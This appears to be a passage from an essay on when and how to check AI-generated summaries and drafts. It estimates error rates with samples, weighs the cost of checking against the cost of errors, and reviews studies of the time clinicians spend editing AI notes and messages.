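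People can also catch many errors when finding them is their only task. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test in which radiologists caught 80% to 89% of the errors planted in radiology reports and GPT-4 caught 82.7%. The fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds per report and GPT-4 took 3.5. Some of the errors were misspellings or mix-ups of left and right, which may be easier to find than a plausible made-up detail. The result still suggests that a separate review by someone doing nothing else can catch many more errors than a glance before signing.

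An organization that can't review every summary thoroughly can review a random sample. This gives an estimate of *p*, though it doesn't catch errors in the other summaries, and a test with planted errors can estimate *d*. The sample has to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds no serious errors in *n* summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n* (the upper 95% confidence limit). After 20 clean summaries, as many as one in seven could still contain a serious error, and it would take 300 to lower the limit to 1%. In the California pilot, entering a rating took a median of 38 seconds, not counting the time to read the note. Even so, most doctors rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, so a clinic would have to pool ratings from many doctors.

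### Using summaries to choose what to read

Another approach lowers the harm an error can do, without changing *p* or *d*. If people use summaries only to decide which documents to read, and then act on the documents themselves, many errors waste only a few minutes of their time.

Suppose the council officer has 60 bridge inspection reports and needs to find the bridges with limits on their use. If a summary mentions a limit that doesn't exist, she opens the report and sees the mistake. An omitted limit is still dangerous, because she never opens the report. She can reduce this risk by asking the AI whether each report sets any limit, instead of requesting a general summary, and by reading a few of the rejected reports at random. If one of them contains a limit, she knows the summaries are unsafe even for sorting.

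### When checking costs more than it saves

For one person who wants to know what a document contains, thorough checking uses up the time the summary saved. If the document is short, they should usually just read it.

Partial checking can still be worthwhile for a long document. A 20,000-word report takes about 83 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading a 500-word summary and looking up ten statements at 30 seconds each takes about seven. The reader saves over an hour but risks missing something the summary left out, which is reasonable for background reading but unwise for a contract they are about to sign.

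Which statements to look up depends on the cost of being wrong. If a statement has a chance *q* of being wrong, a check reveals the error with chance *d*, and relying on it would cost *L* minutes, then a check that takes *k* minutes pays if:

*q* × *d* × *L* > *k*

Suppose that 2% of statements are wrong and that a check catches 80% of the errors. A 30-second check is then worthwhile if an error would be worse than losing about half an hour. If the reader has no links and needs three minutes to find the passage, the error would have to be worse than losing three hours. An error in a drug dose or a notice period easily meets either standard, while an error in the name of the person who opened a meeting rarely does.

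The objection is weaker when someone has to produce the summary anyway, as with a medical note, because the alternative is to write it from scratch. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note, so a draft saves time only if the note would take longer than that to write. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a study at several sites that found only modest time savings from AI scribes. It also cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, though the results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality.

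Some AI drafts don't save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors rated AI-drafted reports for 24 cases about as good as their own. The tool paired the text with charts so the doctors could verify it section by section, which they found helpful. But the reviews took as long as before because the doctors were still responsible for the reports and had to verify everything.

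Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. One of the researchers, Timothy Burdick, told Today's Hospitalist that a doctor who has to change 75% of an AI draft may spend more time and effort than if they had written the message from scratch. The team also found that short drafts save more time because they are easier to fix.

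Full checking makes the most sense when many people will rely on the same summary. If someone who attended a meeting spends 20 minutes correcting its summary, and 30 colleagues each save ten minutes by reading it instead of the transcript, the group saves 280 minutes. If the 30 colleagues each had to check it themselves, they would be better off reading the transcript.
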